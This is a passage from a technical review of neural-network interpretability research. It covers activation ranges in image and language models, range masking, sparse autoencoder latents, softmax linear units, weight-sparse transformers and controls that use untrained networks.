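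For each unit, they used *k*-means clustering to divide the non-zero activities into five ranges. They then searched for the combination of three labels, joined by "or", "and" or "and not", that best matched each range. The score for a match is the area where the labels and the range overlap, divided by the total area that either covers, so a perfect match scores 1.

Some ranges got only vague labels, such as "black or blue or grey". When La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks, every range got a vague label. They concluded that the search defaults to such labels when activity is random, and they called ranges with such labels unspecialised. The table also includes a second network, DenseNet161.

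| Range of activity | Mean score, ResNet18 | Unspecialised, ResNet18 | Unspecialised, DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

The highest scores go with the least informative labels, because a vague label and the lowest range each cover much of every picture and so overlap a good deal by chance. The scores for the upper ranges are low. If a label and a range cover equal areas, a score of 0.10 means that they share only about 18 percent of each area. By contrast, each of the three bands of unit 8 in the logic network would score 1 against the matching connective.

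In ResNet18, the unspecialised range is the lowest one, which is nearest zero because the units' activities can't be negative. The DenseNet161 units can have negative activities, and their unspecialised range is the middle one. In both networks, then, the vaguely labelled range is near zero, as were the bands without definite features in the logic network. The cause may be different, because the DenseNet161 units have no Gaussian curve to map rejected inputs to zero. But activity near zero has little effect on later units in any network, so there is little pressure during training to sort the inputs that produce it.

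The upper ranges gave mixed results. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activity rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, as a polysemantic unit with readable bands would. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85 percent of them polysemantic over the full range. Mu and Andreas had earlier found 31 percent using only the highest activities. The two figures are hard to compare because a unit with five labels has more chances to include an unrelated one. La Rosa and colleagues also acknowledge that the judgement was subjective.

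These ranges may have no gaps between them, so they are not bands in the original sense. La Rosa and colleagues chose five ranges because using more mostly repeated the same labels.

### Overlapping ranges in language models

Haider and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with texts that already had class labels, such as sports, business or technology news, and examining where each class fell on a unit's scale of activity. They studied mainly the next-to-last layer of the language models BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B.

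In nearly every unit, the activities for one class followed a roughly Gaussian distribution. This distribution shows how often each level of activity occurs, so it is unrelated to the Gaussian curve of a value unit. Haider and colleagues defined the range of a class as its mean activity plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, which covers about 98.8 percent of a Gaussian distribution.

The ranges were tested by trying to make a model fail on one class without reducing its accuracy on the others. Neuron masking sets the chosen units to zero for every text, while range masking sets a unit to zero only when its activity falls within the target class's range. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points.

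| Model and texts | Target class, neuron masking | Target class, range masking | Other classes, neuron masking | Other classes, range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Range masking suppressed the target class about as well as neuron masking, and did less harm to the other classes and to Llama's general ability to predict text. For the encyclopedia classes, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 7.0 to 7.9 with range masking and to 12.2 with neuron masking. Part of this advantage is automatic, because range masking changes only some of the activities that neuron masking changes. Even with range masking, Llama lost about half to two thirds of its accuracy on the other classes,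 so its ranges were far from separate.

Ranges this wide overlap unless the classes are very far apart. The table shows how much of one class falls inside the other's range when both have Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation.

| Distance between the means, in standard deviations | Share of one class inside the other's range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 7% |
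| 5 | 1% |

Masking one class leaves the other almost unaffected only when their means are at least about five standard deviations apart. At that separation, a density plot would have a visible gap between the classes, like the gap between two bands.

Few classes in Llama were that far apart. For texts labelled by emotion, 76 percent of the pairwise comparisons showed more than half overlap, and only 4 percent showed less than a quarter. In BERT, the figures for the same texts were 26 and 56 percent. Haider and colleagues used a version of BERT trained further on the task but tested Llama without such training. This may explain much of the difference, because the training rewards a model for separating the classes. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) also reports that a unit's meanings overlap across segments of its activity, although the segments become more uniform as activity rises.

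The activations of one of Llama's units can almost be interpreted as bands. Texts near the middle of its technology range were about subjects such as computer chips. Texts near the top mixed technology with business, and those near the bottom mixed it with sports or world news. However, Haider and colleagues used another language model to identify these themes and gave it the texts' class labels and positions in the range, so its descriptions may partly reflect those hints.

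A method that starts from labels will always produce a range, because even a random group of texts has a mean and a standard deviation. It also can't reveal a property that nobody thought to label. In the 1995 study, by contrast, the analysts could see a band before they knew what its members had in common.

### Single units or combinations of units

The range studies assume that single units are worth interpreting. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces doubts about this to a 1986 paper by Smolensky, whose subsymbols Berkeley tried to find in the logic network. The usual alternative today is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the activities of one layer using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call these units latents or features, and hope that each will respond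 to a single nameable property.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, compared single units with combinations of units in the image network ResNet50. They found the combinations with a related method and collected 15,720 responses from 560 participants. Each trial showed nine images that strongly excited a unit or combination, nine that barely excited it, and two new images. Participants had to choose the new image that belonged with the first nine. They did better with combinations, especially in the deepest layers.

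The strongly exciting images all came from the 150 that excited the unit or combination most. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether single units would be easier to interpret if participants saw each range of activity separately. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range when they compared units with features, and they too found the features much easier to interpret. However, Colin and colleagues point out that only one person did the scoring.

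Haider and colleagues found that range masking of latents did less collateral damage than full masking, which suggests that some latents also have different meanings at different activation levels.

Sun and colleagues found a more serious problem in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Many of the latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens form pairs pointing in opposite directions. Since a latent's activity can't be negative, the autoencoder needs two latents to represent the two ends of one scale. The two latents in one such pair seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, but healthcare and a press conference in another.

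Sun and colleagues then artificially activated one latent or the other while the model continued a text. A language model judged which latent's topic each continuation was closer to. Only 4 percent of its judgements were "unclear" when it had examples of the topics from the same text, compared with 71 percent when the examples came from other texts. If a latent's meaning depends on the text, dividing its activity into ranges won't help, because no level of activity has a fixed meaning.

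Arora and colleagues provide evidence in favour of single units. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, then fixed all but the top-ranked ones at their average activity. About 200 units were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb almost completely. About as many sparse-autoencoder latents were needed to do the same.

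Earlier comparisons favoured latents partly because researchers recorded a layer's output after its last set of weights had mixed the units' activities together. Recording the activities before this step reduced the number of components needed by a factor of about 100.

The result shows that a few units can account for one behaviour, but not that each has a single meaning across all inputs. It also doesn't test whether intermediate levels of activity have separate meanings. Depth may also matter. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), early layers of language models represent many properties with combinations of units, while middle layers seem to have units dedicated to particular properties.

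### An activation function chosen for readability

The Alberta group's results suggested that an unusual activation function could make a network easier to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this in language models at the AI company Anthropic. Their softmax linear unit multiplies its net input, *x*, by a fraction that depends on the net inputs of the whole layer:

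activity of unit *i* = *x*ᵢ · exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*x*ⱼ)

The sum includes every unit in the layer, so units with large net inputs suppress the rest. Net inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 produce activities of about 2, 0, 2 and 0. If one unit has a net input of 4 and three have 0, the first keeps an activity of nearly 4. But if all four have a net input of 1, each has an activity of 0.25. A property spread over many units therefore produces a weak signal, which favours representing it with a dedicated unit.

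Competition between units makes a unit more likely to have only one meaning, whereas a value unit's curve makes inputs that produce the same level of activity more likely to resemble each other.

In blinded tests, people quickly found a clear explanation for 60 percent of the units, compared with 35 percent in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models. On its own, the new function made a model perform only as well as an ordinary one 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activities to a standard overall size.

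They suspected that normalisation worked partly by letting superposition back in, as could happen in a layer of eight units. If one unit has a net input of 2 and the rest have 0, that unit's activity is about 1.03. If four units have a net input of 1 and the rest have 0, each of those four has an activity of only 0.18. Normalisation subtracts the average activity and divides by the standard deviation, so the four weak activities become 1 and the four zeros become −1. This gives the spread-out pattern the same overall strength as the normalised single-unit pattern.

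Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activities before normalisation, where the spread-out pattern is easy to overlook, but later layers receive it at full strength. They concluded that their activation function might make some features more readable by "hiding" others, though they still considered it a net gain. Dawson and Piercey had raised a similar concern about the logic network, that an observer's interpretation of a band can differ from the band's effect on the units that receive the signal.

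### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the weights instead of changing the activation function. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

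The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, as much of the network as possible was removed while keeping its error below a fixed limit. The remaining circuit was about one sixteenth the size of the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

When inputs are binary, removing weights would encourage banding because it limits the number of possible net inputs. Most units in a transformer receive graded signals, so this limit doesn't apply to them. Gao and colleagues still found components whose level of activity had a clear meaning. In the circuit for closing strings, one component was positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one.

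Another component encoded how deeply a Python list was nested. The model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, so a nested list produced more activity than a flat one of the same length. A later part of the network closed two brackets if this activity exceeded a threshold and one if it didn't.

A density plot might not reveal this meaning. One opening bracket in 10 tokens and two in 20 both average 0.1, so a plot of texts of different lengths would put flat and nested lists in the same place. Bands for each depth would be clear only among texts of similar length. Gao and colleagues predicted from the same averaging step that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

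They list graded activity as a limitation of their approach, because a full explanation has to cover how active a component is as well as when it is active. Computation is a larger obstacle. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights in such networks have a role that people can describe. They set one weight to zero, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose 100 rules for when the weight mattered. To pass, a rule had to satisfy three conditions:

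- Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage.
- Restoring it everywhere else had to undo at most 25 percent.
- The rule could apply to no more than half of all tokens.

They then tested the best rule for each weight on ten new samples of text. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably on new text |
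|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, short stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The two short-story models have the same architecture, so they provide the fairest comparison. Sparse training made weights about six times as likely to have a reliable description, though most still had none.

The drop between the columns suggests that bands found in a sample of text may be misleading. In Pythia-70m, 12 percent of the weights seemed readable at first, but almost none of them did on new text. The 1995 study avoided this problem because its 576 arguments were the complete problem set, so a definite feature was true of every possible member of its band.

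### Readable structure in untrained networks

A description can be accurate on new text without reflecting anything the model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread.

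A language model wrote a description of each latent in a sample, then used it to judge whether the tokens that activated the latent were marked correctly. In the larger models, the descriptions for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. The trained models had a clearer advantage at the smallest sizes.

Latents in the trained models did become more abstract in later layers, responding to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random copies still responded to one or a few particular tokens. Even a random network processes the same word in a similar way each time, so a latent that detects one word can be described accurately without reflecting anything the network learned.

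Berkeley's account of the logic network reports no control of this kind. Plotting the hidden units before training would not be a very demanding control. Piercey and Dawson, for example, used initial weights between −0.1 and 0.1. With weights that small and μ at 0, a value unit with the 14 logic inputs would have an activity above about 0.7 for nearly every argument. The dots would form a single cluster, and almost any trained unit would look well organised by comparison.

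A better control would shuffle a trained unit's weights among its inputs without changing the size of any weight. The illustrative version of unit 8 has weights of 0.22 and −1.09 on the two connective bits, zero on the other 12, and μ at −0.03. If shuffling moved the two weights to the negation bits of the first premise, the unit would have four bands, at 1.00, 0.82, 0.11 and 0.03, each with two constant bits. An analyst could still label every band, for example "the first letter is negated and the second is not", even though the weights were placed at random.

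Drawing all 14 weights at random, as Heap and colleagues did with their language models, would probably blur the bands. That would show that training had concentrated the unit's weights on a few inputs, but not that those inputs were useful. To show that, an analyst has to check whether the bands match something the task requires. Unit 8's bands match the three connectives exactly, and a random shuffle would put both weights on the connective bits only about once in 91 attempts.
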